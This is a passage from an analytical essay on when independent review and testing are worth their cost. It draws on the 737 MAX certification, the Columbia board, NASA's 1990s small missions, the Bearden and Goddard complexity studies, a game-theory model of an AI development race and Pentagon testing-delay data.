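Boeing didn't send the FAA a new safety assessment for the stronger version of MCAS. It had tested an unwanted activation in a simulator and assumed that pilots would recognise and respond to it within seconds. But those tests left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off, which the crews of both aircraft had to deal with at the same time. Federal investigators later found that some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the larger tail movement, but the engineers responsible for judging the system's safety did not.

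A panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities wrote the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA could not have properly judged Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS, because the agency knew too little about the software and had only "limited involvement". Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the panel also found that the project had too few FAA specialists and saw signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who held FAA authority.

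A year later, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, accused Boeing of withholding crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Their complaint carries less weight on this point because the international panel had already found that Boeing kept key information from pilots and regulators.

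The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 by amending the 737's existing certificate, which made the agency especially dependent on Boeing's information. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) counts the MAX as the 12th derivative of the original aircraft. Reviewers of a derivative concentrate on what has changed, which avoids a lot of repeated work but is only safe if somebody tells them about every important change.

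The FAA could have stopped the 737 MAX but didn't know enough to see why it should, and the Boeing staff who knew more weren't independent. More signatures from either group would probably not have helped. The first production F-117 may have crashed for a similar reason, if somebody changed the order of its wiring without telling the factory workers. In both cases, people could learn little about the new design from a check that was good enough for the old one. The FAA set up a board of independent experts for the redesign of MCAS, and the board's findings are in the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

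### The Columbia board's remedy

NASA's space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat these strikes as a maintenance problem.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle program had plenty of procedures. In its view, the program's managers and engineers had followed "layered and cumbersome regulations" instead of the fundamentals of safety. It therefore focused on who made the decisions and recommended a separate engineering authority for the shuttle.

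Spaceflight Now lists the proposed duties. The authority would set technical standards, and nobody else could waive them. It would also analyse hazards, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and decide which events counted as anomalies. This last power may sound minor, but once the programme had classed foam strikes as routine, nobody had to justify flying with them. The money was to come directly from NASA headquarters, and the authority would have no responsibility for the programme's costs or schedule. (The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board has the opposite arrangement, since the official who runs it is also responsible for speed.)

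According to Warwick, board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." OceanGate set its own margins, first aiming for a safety factor of 2.25 and later settling on 1.25. The lower figure matched an international standard, but nobody outside the company had to agree that it was enough for an untried material.

NASA carried out part of the plan. It formed an engineering and safety centre that does its own tests and analysis, according to its 2004 response to the board. It first gave the technical authority to its chief engineer, and later ran it through the engineering heads of its field centres, who don't report to the programmes. NASA's projects now send waiver requests to this Technical Authority. The authority is arguably less independent than the board wanted, because a field centre benefits when the programmes it hosts do well.

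An independent task group judged that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight, according to BTW Media. Discovery flew in July 2005 and shed a large piece of foam from a different part of the tank, so NASA paused the flights again. Before the following launch, in 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both voted against flying because of the remaining foam, but NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't appeal, since the crew could have waited for rescue on the space station, and the shuttle came home safely. Under the reformed system, the two officials got their objections on record, which the engineers worried about Columbia had not managed to do, but someone responsible for the schedule still made the final decision.

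### The objection that outsiders know too little

Engineers often complain that outside reviewers don't understand what they are reviewing, and the 737 MAX is good evidence for this. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that an international panel found the FAA lacked the expertise to understand MCAS. Reviewers who lack expertise can do harm by taking up the team's time with questions that don't matter and then giving an approval that everyone else relies on.

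However, the FAA was unaware of some things because Boeing did not tell it, and a rule that every important change goes to the reviewer would solve that problem. Outsiders can also know more than the team. Electroimpact understood carbon fibre manufacturing better than OceanGate did, and the people who signed the industry letter had long experience with submersibles.

The Columbia board proposed that the outside reviewers be full-time engineers who keep the hazard records and do their own analysis, so that they learn the machine without working for the programme. This is expensive because it requires a second group of good engineers who don't build anything. The engineers who know the machine best will often have worked on it and may hope to do so again, which makes them less independent.

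Reviewers don't need to know as much as the team, though, if the team has to provide the evidence. A reviewer with no expertise in carbon fibre could have asked at what depth a hull made by the five-layer method had failed in testing. OceanGate could not have answered, because it had never tested one to failure.

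## Failure rates in NASA's faster, cheaper missions

The investigators of the Titan and the 737 MAX could identify missing checks, but a single accident can't show how often projects with lighter review fail. That takes a set of similar projects, including the ones that went well. NASA produced such a set in the 1990s, when it built small spacecraft under a policy called "faster, better, cheaper". These spacecraft are about the most favourable case for taking risks, because they carried no people and a failure meant losing only money and scientific results.

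### How the policy worked

Daniel Goldin, who became NASA's administrator in 1992, promoted the "faster, better, cheaper" policy while the agency's budget was shrinking. Some large science missions had by then taken more than a decade to develop, their costs kept rising, and they often flew with outdated technology, according to the National Research Council's *Assessment of Mission Size Trade-offs for NASA's Earth and Space Science Missions* (2000).

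According to The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, January 2026* (2026), NASA capped the cost and development time of the new missions, cancelled projects that went over budget and tolerated some failures. Scientists proposed many of the missions and then managed the whole project through a NASA centre. The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board's *Report on Project Management in NASA* (2000) explains that managers could work outside NASA's traditional methods, with smaller teams and a design cut to fit the budget. NASA also moved from "oversight" of its contractors to "insight", with far fewer people monitoring their work.

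The best-known success was Mars Pathfinder, which landed on airbags in July 1997 and released a small rover. It took 36 months to develop, and the spacecraft cost $135 million in 1997 dollars, according to data from Smart, Fryer and Born in *Exploring the Limits of “Faster, Better, Cheaper” With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*, a set of slides from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Lunar Prospector, which mapped the Moon from orbit, took 30 months to develop, and its spacecraft cost $34 million.

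The National Research Council found that shorter projects had lowered costs and involved more scientists, and it wanted NASA to use suitable parts of the faster, cheaper approach on missions of every size. It concluded that streamlining administration had proved worthwhile, but that streamlining technical management needed great care because some of those changes had probably contributed to the loss of spacecraft.

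### How many missions NASA lost

The council named four losses: the Earth satellites Lewis and Wide-Field Infrared Explorer (WIRE), Mars Climate Orbiter, and Mars Polar Lander. Three of the four failed in 1999, which helps explain why the policy's reputation collapsed so quickly.

The failure rate depends on which missions one counts. The Goddard file lists 42 small American spacecraft from the 1990s and labels 20 of them as NASA missions. One of the 20, Clark, never flew. Of the 19 that launched, the council names 4 as lost, a failure rate of 21 percent. Two small probes called Deep Space 2 travelled to Mars with the Polar Lander and also disappeared. Counting them as one separate mission raises the rate to 5 of 20, or 25 percent.

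The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space, used a stricter rule that counted damaged or partly successful missions as unsuccessful. It found success rates of 74 percent for all NASA missions, 86 percent for Earth-orbiting missions and 50 percent for planetary missions (Bitten, 2008, *Perspectives on NASA Mission Cost and Schedule Performance Trends*).

These samples are all small. With 4 losses in 19 launches, the underlying failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent.

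### Mars Climate Orbiter

Mars Climate Orbiter launched in December 1998 to study the Martian weather and relay signals from Mars Polar Lander. Lockheed Martin built both spacecraft in Denver, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated them.

The orbiter used spinning wheels to stay pointed in the right direction. Sunlight pressing on its single, off-centre solar panel gradually changed the speed of the wheels, and small thrusters had to fire now and then to bring them back within their limits. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, so the navigators needed to know how strong the push was.

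The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board (1999) traced the loss to ground software that calculated the push from each thruster firing. The specification required newton-seconds, a metric unit, but the software produced pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so JPL's navigation software underestimated every push by that factor. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, because engineers had dropped a planned daily flip of the spacecraft that would have cancelled the effect of sunlight on it, and hadn't told the navigators.

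After the last course correction in September 1999, navigators expected the Mars Climate Orbiter to pass 226 kilometres above Mars. Their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres during the final week, and to 110 kilometres an hour before arrival. The lowest altitude the orbiter could survive was 80 kilometres. It actually passed at about 57 kilometres, and NASA permanently lost contact with it.

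Noel Hinners, a Lockheed Martin vice president, told the Los Angeles Times that the engineers forgot to check the specification (*String of Missteps Doomed Orbiter; JPL Found at Fault*). People will always make mistakes like this, so it is more useful to ask why nobody caught it. The board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. In such a test, someone enters a thruster firing of known strength and checks the navigation program's output. An error by a factor of 4.45 would have been hard to miss, and the test needs no spacecraft or expensive equipment.

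The navigators had another chance to catch the problem during the flight. File errors kept them from using the thruster data for four months, but within a week of starting to use it in April 1999, they could see that something was wrong. They tried to resolve it by email instead of using JPL's formal procedure for reporting anomalies, which would have kept the question open until somebody answered it. The spacecraft was also sending its own, correct calculations to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn this until long after launch.

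The problem was hard to see in the tracking data because navigators measured the orbiter's speed towards or away from Earth, while most of the push was sideways. The office was also flying three Mars missions at once, and only a team leader and one navigator handled the orbiter. Shortly before arrival, staff discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbiter's path, but nobody had prepared one.

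The specification and the anomaly procedure both still applied. In its second report, the Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board found that NASA already had good processes, which the project failed to follow. The board partly blamed cuts in money and staff. To save money, the project's managers had largely kept JPL's technical divisions out of the design work, and JPL had almost no oversight of how Lockheed Martin developed the spacecraft's subsystems. By exempting the project from this supervision, NASA made some of the remaining rules ineffective. The board wanted rigorous reviews of the contractor's work, which this project hadn't had, but it didn't want NASA staff to go back to watching every task.

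### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander disappeared when it reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It was meant to descend on rocket engines and switch them off when sensors in its legs felt the ground. The most likely explanation, according to a report produced under the charter of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), is that unfolding the legs high above the surface jolted the sensors, and the software stored this as a landing signal. When the software began to check for a landing, about 40 metres up, it would have found the stored signal and shut off the engines. The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody could confirm this.

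Engineers had tested the unfolding of the lander's legs on the ground, but the sensors were wired incorrectly, so no false signal appeared. After correcting the wiring, they repeated only the part of the test that simulated touchdown. A second unfolding test would probably have revealed the fault, and proper change control would have called for one.

Outside reviewers had a late chance to find the leg sensor problem. The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board also examined the lander because NASA wanted to avoid a second loss, and on 21 October one of its members attended a review of the landing. Three weeks before the landing, the board recommended independent reviews of every critical event and a fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a possible failure and work back to everything that could cause it. Its summary of recommendations doesn't mention the leg sensors. The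 reviewers had only a few weeks to learn a complicated machine and might have done better if NASA had brought them in two years earlier.

### Bearden's complexity index

Both Mars losses involved a missing check, and both projects were short of time and money. In May 2000 David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation tried to measure how much time and money is too little. He studied more than 40 American missions launched from 1990 to 1999, including some that weren't NASA's.

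Bearden needed a way to compare spacecraft of different complexity, because a simple satellite can be cheap and still have plenty of room in its budget for testing. He ranked each spacecraft against the others on 21 features, such as mass, power and data rate. A spacecraft heavier than 80 percent of the others would score about 0.8 for mass. He averaged the 21 scores to get a complexity index, *x*, which runs from 0 for the simplest to 1 for the most complex.

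He then fitted a curve for cost in millions of 1997 dollars and another for development time in months:

cost = 2.2258*e*^(3.9235*x*)

time = 20.442*e*^(1.2412*x*)

Under these formulas, a rise of 0.1 in the index adds about 48 percent to the cost and 13 percent to the time. The cost curve has an *R*² of 0.80, so complexity accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in cost. The time curve has an *R*² of only 0.46, so two equally complex spacecraft could easily take very different times to build.

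A spacecraft far below the cost or schedule curve had less money or time than others of similar complexity. For Mars Climate Orbiter, with a complexity index of 0.89, the schedule formula gives 20.442 × *e*^(1.2412 × 0.89), or about 62 months, but its builders took 30. That difference alone is not strong evidence that they hurried too much, because Mars Global Surveyor was even further below the curve and succeeded. Its index of 1.00 gives about 71 months, and it took 18.

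The table repeats the calculation for all nine spacecraft that the Goddard file labels as NASA planetary missions, using the index values from that file. Smart and colleagues seem to have approximated those values from published graphs of Bearden's results, so the second decimal place is probably unreliable.

| Spacecraft | Index | Months predicted | Months taken | Cost predicted ($ million) | Actual cost ($ million) | Lost? |
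|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor | 1.00 | 71 | 18 | 113 | 111 | No |
| Deep Space 1 | 0.90 | 62 | 33 | 76 | 83 | No |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | 0.89 | 62 | 30 | 73 | 78 | Yes |
| NEAR | 0.89 | 62 | 36 | 73 | 67 | No |
| Clementine | 0.89 | 62 | 18 | 73 | 42 | No |
| Mars Polar Lander | 0.77 | 53 | 30 | 46 | 78 | Yes |
| ACE | 0.75 | 52 | 45 | 42 | 47 | No |
| Mars Pathfinder | 0.73 | 51 | 36 | 39 | 135 | No |
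| Lunar Prospector | 0.67 | 47 | 30 | 31 | 34 | No |

All nine spacecraft took less time than the curve predicts, but only two were lost. Both cost more than predicted, so by this measure they had too little time but enough money. Clementine had the same index as Mars Climate Orbiter, with about half the money and 12 fewer months. It mapped the Moon, although a malfunction later made it miss a planned visit to an asteroid.

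Some of the differences have ordinary explanations. Mars Global Surveyor carried spare copies of instruments from Mars Observer, a much more expensive probe that NASA had lost in 1993, so much of the work was finished before its 18-month development period began. (The loss of Mars Observer also shows that traditional projects can fail.) Pathfinder, often cited as proof that Mars missions can be cheap, cost more than three times what the curve predicts for its complexity. Its team may have spent the extra money on tests that the 1998 spacecraft didn't get, but the file doesn't show how the team spent it.

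### Goddard's reply

The Goddard team thought Bearden's results didn't match its own experience, and tried to reproduce them in July 2000. The team had a stake in the outcome because Goddard had built several of the small missions.

Smart and colleagues left out two non-NASA missions they had no data for. They also cut the 21 features to 14, because some measured nearly the same thing. For instance, two of Bearden's features were a spacecraft's maximum power at the start and at the end of its life, so power counted twice. With these changes, the *R*² fell from 0.80 to 0.66 for cost and from 0.46 to 0.07 for development time, which is practically no relationship. The development-time result depends too much on two missions and some overlapping features to be a safe basis for deciding how long a project needs.

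The study also found that only half of the failed missions were below average in cost or schedule for their complexity, which is roughly what one would expect if hurrying had nothing to do with failure.

The Goddard team also objected that the index mostly measured size. A spacecraft's launch mass alone accounted for about 82 percent of the variation in its complexity score. About half the missions in the data weren't NASA's, and several were tiny satellites designed to work for only hours or days. These extended the low-cost end of the cost curve and made the fit look better. When the team removed the non-NASA missions from its approximation of Bearden's data, the *R*² for cost fell from 0.78 to 0.51.

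Goddard's TRACE and WIRE satellites each had a complexity index of 0.55 and took 24 months to develop, and they cost $21 million and $22 million respectively. Bearden's curves can't explain why TRACE worked but WIRE failed, so the cause must have been something else, such as a particular design error or test.

Bearden's supporters can defend the curves with the later versions that Bitten presents, which cover more missions, use more features, and have an *R*² of about 0.7 for development time. Complex spacecraft probably do take longer to develop, but the dispute is over whether spacecraft below the curve fail more often, and a good fit between complexity and time doesn't show that. Smart and colleagues pointed out that the model never measured risk directly.

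The stronger part of Bearden's case is that complexity itself is associated with failure. In the Aerospace figures for NASA missions, failed and impaired missions averaged 93 percent complexity, and successful ones 58 percent. This could mean that complex missions needed more checking than they got, or only that they are harder to carry out.

### Missions that cannot launch late

Bitten, Bearden and two colleagues looked for the effect of haste differently, by comparing Mars projects with Earth satellites. Earth and Mars are suitably positioned for a launch only about every two years, so if a Mars project is running late, its managers have to cut work or wait two years. An Earth satellite can usually launch later. The comparison might therefore show how a fixed launch date affects a project.

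| | Planetary | Earth-orbiting |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 10 | 56 |
| Average schedule growth | 3.9% | 38.3% |
| Successful | 30% | 84% |
| Partly successful | 40% | 7% |
| Catastrophic failure | 30% | 9% |

The planetary missions kept to their schedules but failed much more often. Bitten writes that they "failed or impaired twice as often", but his own figures show a rate more than four times as high, 70 percent (7 of 10 missions) against 16 percent (9 of 56). Chance alone would produce so large a gap only about once in 900 tries. The evidence is much weaker for catastrophic failures alone. There were 3 in 10 missions against 5 in 56, a difference that chance would produce almost one time in ten.

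The gap in overall success is real, but the launch date may not be the cause. Planetary missions are also harder. A spacecraft arriving at Mars has one chance to enter orbit or land, and it is too far from Earth for controllers to step in, whereas the operators of an Earth satellite can often put it in safe mode and take a week to decide what to do. On the Aerospace index, which has its faults, NASA's planetary missions had an average complexity of 82 percent and its Earth-orbiting missions 60 percent. Planetary missions would probably still fail more often even with unlimited time.

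Separating the effect of a fixed launch date from that of a mission's difficulty would require equally difficult missions with and without a fixed date, and there are hardly any. The closest thing in Bitten's slides is the project for the two Mars Exploration Rovers, which launched in 2003. The Aerospace method suggested that their 33-month schedule was too short. Under faster, better, cheaper, NASA had capped both schedules and budgets. It couldn't move the rovers' launch date, but it paid for double and triple shifts and extra test equipment, and the cost rose from $299 million to $420 million. Both rovers worked for years. This is only one project, but it suggests that a fixed date is less dangerous when managers can spend whatever the testing requires.

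### Whether NASA overreacted

All of these studies count failures. Dillon and Madsen (2015) argue in *Faster-Better-Cheaper Projects* that this is the wrong measure, because NASA deliberately accepted more failures in exchange for cheaper missions. They found that, among all of NASA's uncrewed missions launched between 1974 and 2007, the faster, better, cheaper ones produced more scientific publications per dollar than the others. In their view, the stigma of two famous losses stopped NASA from learning from a policy that had worked.

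An example with invented numbers shows how this can be true. Suppose a traditional mission costs $1 billion, has a 95 percent chance of working and leads to 500 papers if it works. On average it produces 475 papers, or 0.475 per million dollars. A small mission costs $150 million, has a 75 percent chance of working and leads to 120 papers if it works. On average it produces 90 papers, or 0.60 per million dollars. The small missions fail five times as often but produce about 26 percent more papers per dollar. They would produce more per dollar as long as fewer than about 41 percent of them failed.

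This is the best argument for the policy, and a list of dramatic accidents does not refute it. But it assumes that all papers are equally valuable. In the example, the large mission is the better choice if one of its papers is worth more than about 1.26 papers from a small mission. Counting papers also leaves out how losing one mission affects others. Mars Climate Orbiter was supposed to relay the Polar Lander's signals, and the National Research Council worried that later Mars missions would have to go ahead without the information the lost ones should have collected.

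Work on even smaller spacecraft has produced a similar result. *Achievements and Lessons Learned from Successful Small Satellite Missions* (2022) reports that missions with CubeSats, small satellites built from standard cubes, publish on average about 1.5 percent as many papers as a large NASA mission, but more papers per dollar. The comparison overstates the small satellites' value for money because it covers only successful missions, while a programme's budget must also cover failures. A larger share of their papers is also about engineering rather than science.

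### The 2026 analysis of 90 missions

NASA administrator Jared Isaacman has written that ten $100 million missions with a few failures would be better than one late mission costing over $1 billion. Ari Koeppel and Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society tested this idea on 90 NASA science missions launched between 1994 and 2023. They counted only papers cited more than 100 times, which partly addresses the objection to Dillon and Madsen's measure.

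According to Universe Today's *Why NASA's Cheapest Missions Produce the Least Science*, missions costing less than $100 million produced none of the highly cited papers in planetary science, 0.02 percent of those in astrophysics and 7.9 percent of those in heliophysics, the study of the Sun and its effects. Nine of these missions returned no science. Six missions costing $100 million to $450 million failed, and none above that did. Failure rates would be more informative, but calculating them requires the number of missions in each price range.

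The shares are also hard to interpret without comparing them with spending. If the cheapest missions received 2 percent of the money for heliophysics and produced 7.9 percent of the important papers, they were good value. The planetary result doesn't need this comparison, because every planetary mission in the cheapest group failed.

Koeppel and Dreier don't conclude that NASA should build only giant missions. In *University-Led NASA Missions Produce High Impact, Cost-Effective Science*, Pyati reports that missions costing $250 million to $750 million gave the most high-impact science per dollar and typically took about six years to produce results. In January, The Planetary Society had put the best range at $500 million to $1 billion, so the limits probably depend on how the missions are grouped. The society campaigns for more space science funding and opposed the cuts that made cheap missions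 attractive, so there is reason to want the full data, but not to dismiss the finding.

Dillon and Madsen may disagree with Koeppel and Dreier less than the headlines suggest. Lunar Prospector succeeded in 1998 for $63 million, so Koeppel and Dreier's claim that every planetary mission under $100 million failed can be true only if costs are counted in today's money, since prices have roughly doubled. Pathfinder, one of the great successes of faster, better, cheaper, falls within the range they recommend, because its spacecraft alone would now cost about $270 million. The 1990s missions were cheap compared with earlier ones, but many cost several times as much as the missions Isaacman has in mind.

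The current version of the policy has a short and poor record in planetary science. Koeppel (2025) writes in *Lower-cost space missions like NASA's ESCAPADE are starting to deliver exciting science* that NASA has selected five missions under its programme for small planetary spacecraft. Three failed after launch because of equipment problems that tighter management might have caught, and a fourth is in storage. The fifth, ESCAPADE, left for Mars in November 2025 with two small probes, at an expected total cost of $94.2 million. Koeppel helped develop its cameras. He also reports that none of the missions in NASA's most risk-tolerant class, introduced in 2009, has launched on schedule, and that only four stayed within budget.

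## When skipping a review is worth the risk

NASA accepted more failures in exchange for cheaper missions. A manager who wants to skip one review on one project faces the same choice on a smaller scale, and has to compare the money and time the review would take with the harm it might prevent. Simple arithmetic settles some of these cases, and in others it at least shows which number people disagree about.

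### A rule for a single review

Suppose a design has a chance *p* of containing a serious defect, which will cause a loss *L* if nobody finds it. A review finds the defect with probability *d*, and the team can then fix it early at a lower cost, *F*. The review costs *c* and delays the project by *t* months, at a cost of *D* per month.

Without the review, the expected loss is *pL*. With the review, the team expects to pay *pdF* for early fixes and *p*(1 − *d*)*L* for defects that the reviewers miss. The difference is *pd*(*L* − *F*), so the review pays if:

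*p* × *d* × (*L* − *F*) > *c* + *D* × *t*

Suppose, using invented figures with money in millions of dollars, that *p* = 0.1, *d* = 0.6, *F* = 5, *c* = 1, *D* = 2 and *t* = 3. The right-hand side is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. If *L*, the cost of the defect, is 50, the left-hand side is 0.1 × 0.6 × 45 = 2.7, and the team should skip the review. If *L* is 2,000, the left-hand side is 119.7, about 17 times what the review costs. The two sides are equal when *L* is about 122.

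Skipping a review is therefore sometimes the right decision, as with a cheap prototype flown over an empty desert. Delay accounts for 6 of the 7 million in the example, which shows why slow reviews are so unpopular. If the reviewers finished in three weeks instead of three months, the total would fall to about 2.4 million, and the review would be worth its cost even at a loss of 50 million.

Bad reviewers change the result just as much. If they found only 5 percent of serious defects instead of 60 percent, the review would be worth its cost only if the loss exceeded about 1,400 million. An engineer who calls a particular review board useless may well be right, but on any project that could do a lot of harm, that is a reason to get a better board.

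### Who supplies the numbers

The least certain number is usually *p*, and the people who estimate it often want to proceed. In the example with a loss of 2,000, the review is worth doing if *p* is above about 0.6 percent. A manager who honestly believes that the chance of a serious defect is 1 in 1,000 will skip the review, but hardly any team knows a new design well enough to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10.

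British financial companies showed this kind of confidence when their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), asked how well they managed changes to their computer systems. According to the FCA's *Implementing technology change*, most reported mature capabilities in 2018 and 2019. Yet such changes caused 17 percent of the nearly 1,000 serious incidents that companies reported to the FCA in 2019, and were consistently among the main causes of failure.

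It is safer to start from the failure rate of similar projects and adjust it. NASA lost about a fifth of its small missions in the 1990s, so the manager of another one would have needed very good evidence to put *p* at 1 in 1,000. Reviewers can be biased too, usually in the other direction. People blame them for a crash they failed to prevent but rarely for a delay, so reviewers have reason to exaggerate *p* and treat *D* as zero.

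The rule also gives the wrong answer when people outside the project bear part of the loss. Suppose the company in the example expects to pay only 100 of the 2,000 million, and its customers and neighbours would bear the rest. Its own calculation gives 0.06 × 95, or 5.7, which is less than 7, so it skips a review that is worth far more to everyone together. The passengers on the 737 MAX had no say in how Boeing tested its software. Delay can also harm outsiders, as it did American troops waiting for mine-resistant vehicles, so the calculation has to include what outsiders lose from both failure and delay.

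Multiplying a loss by its probability doesn't account for whether the loss can be reversed. The rule treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 2,000 million as equal to a certain loss of 2 million. That is reasonable for a government that can pay for another probe, but not for a company worth 500 million, which the larger loss would destroy. If each project carried a 2 percent chance of destroying the company, it would have about a 36 percent chance of surviving 50 of them. For losses like this, and for deaths, it makes more sense to set a maximum acceptable probability and then work out what it would cost to stay below it. Delay can also do permanent harm, especially in a war, so the risk of irreversible harm is not always a reason to do the review.

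### How a rival changes the cost of delay

The cost of a month's delay depends partly on what competitors do in that month. Suppose 1.5 million of the 2 million in the example comes from losing ground to a rival that skips its own review. If both companies had to do the review, neither would lose ground, so *D* would fall to 0.5 million. The total cost of the review would then fall to 2.5 million, and it would pay for itself even if the possible loss were only 50 million. Each company can therefore have a good reason to skip the review, even though both would be better off if both did it.

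*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a more extreme case, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. The model can also describe any other technology race with a large prize for finishing first.

Each of *n* teams chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

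Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A team can easily win the race by cutting its precautions when μ is small, but it gains little by doing so when μ is large, because differences in capability then usually decide the winner.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The two effects balance when:

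*s* = μ / (*en*)

If μ is at least as large as *en*, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*).

Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas for a race with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no capabilities are known | If each team knows its own | If every team knows all of them |
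|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity between them and, more surprisingly, more information all make a disaster more likely. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When all teams have full information, the leading team cuts its precautions if the second team is close behind, and its safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, the level of enmity.

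There are exceptions. Full information can be safer than private information if μ and enmity (*e*) are both low. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. For example, with μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five cuts the risk from about 2.1 to 0.5 percent.

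Defenders of speed often argue that a careful team should try to get far ahead so that it has time to be careful, and the formula for the leader supports this argument. The model supports agreements between teams at least as strongly. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, all of which reduce enmity or the number of teams.

The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or *e* for a real race. The model also assumes that safety always slows teams down. A reader in the online discussion *AI arms race* objected that teams may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all. This is a good objection, because OceanGate lost two years when its first hull cracked. The reader also suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

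In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to having no information, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Competing AI companies now publish their models' test scores, so they know much more about one another.

### Whether testing makes weapons late

Many arguments for skipping a review assume that the review would cause a long delay. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) has checked this assumption against the records of weapon programmes that ran late.

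In 2011 the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, J. Michael Gilmore, and its chief weapons buyer, Ashton Carter, signed a memo on 40 programmes with significant delays. According to *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011), problems found during testing had delayed 37 of them. ExecutiveGov reports that testing itself had delayed only seven, and that problems with the testing were never a principal cause.

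A larger study followed, DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014). The office studied 115 of the 320 programmes on its oversight list, all of which were at least six months late and had a decision on full-rate production after 2000. It left out a few classified programmes. Most of the 115 were delayed for more than one reason.

| Reason for delay | Programmes, out of 115 |
|---|---|
| Performance problem found in testing | 87 |
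| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
| Manufacturing, software or integration | 61 |
| Problems in carrying out the tests | 26 |

All 26 programmes that had trouble carrying out their tests also had at least one other reason for being late. Sixteen of them were Navy programmes, which often had trouble because a ship or a target wasn't available.

In the decision rule, the time a team spends repairing a real fault belongs in *F*, because the fault would exist even without testing. A manager who adds that time to *t* blames the review for the defect. Delays caused by the tests themselves do belong in *t*, so managers of a Navy programme can fairly complain about waiting months for a target ship.

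A late production decision doesn't always keep a weapon from the troops. In the longest delay on the list, the Army postponed its full-rate production decision on the Patriot PAC-3 missile defence system by at least 15 years, after tests in 2002 showed that it didn't meet all its main requirements. But the Army kept buying missiles in the meantime, and used Patriot in Iraq in 2003. It performed well against simple ballistic missiles, as expected from the tests. Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three allied airmen. The decision on the Reaper drone came more than seven years late without affecting deliveries.

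The test office was judging its own work and had a good reason to want this answer. Inside Defense reported that the 2014 study could help the office's supporters in an expected fight in Congress over its independence. The totals count reasons for delay instead of months, so they don't show how much of each delay came from testing. Because the office studied only late programmes, the study doesn't show how much time testing takes on a programme that runs to plan, or whether the planned tests are too long to begin with.

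GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) examined disputes between the Pentagon's operational testing office and weapon programmes, and found few significant ones and only limited increases in cost and schedule. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015) reports that GAO blamed larger problems on concurrency, the overlap of development and production.

Cost is also a weak reason to skip a review. DOT&E's *Testing Doesn't Cost It Pays* (2011) put the average cost of operational testing at 0.65 percent of total programme cost across 76 programmes.

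Testing earlier may even save time. In 2020 GAO compared weapon programmes that did and didn't follow certain practices, such as testing a complete prototype before the critical design review. Schedule growth was 30 to 40 percentage points lower in programmes that followed them, depending on the practice. This doesn't prove that early testing saved the time, because programmes that test early may also be better run in other ways.

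The 2025 cuts to the test office have not yet visibly sped up programmes, though it is too early to expect much. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that the current average delivery time of more than 12 years may be optimistic, because some programmes hadn't updated their dates.

### Outside approval of software changes

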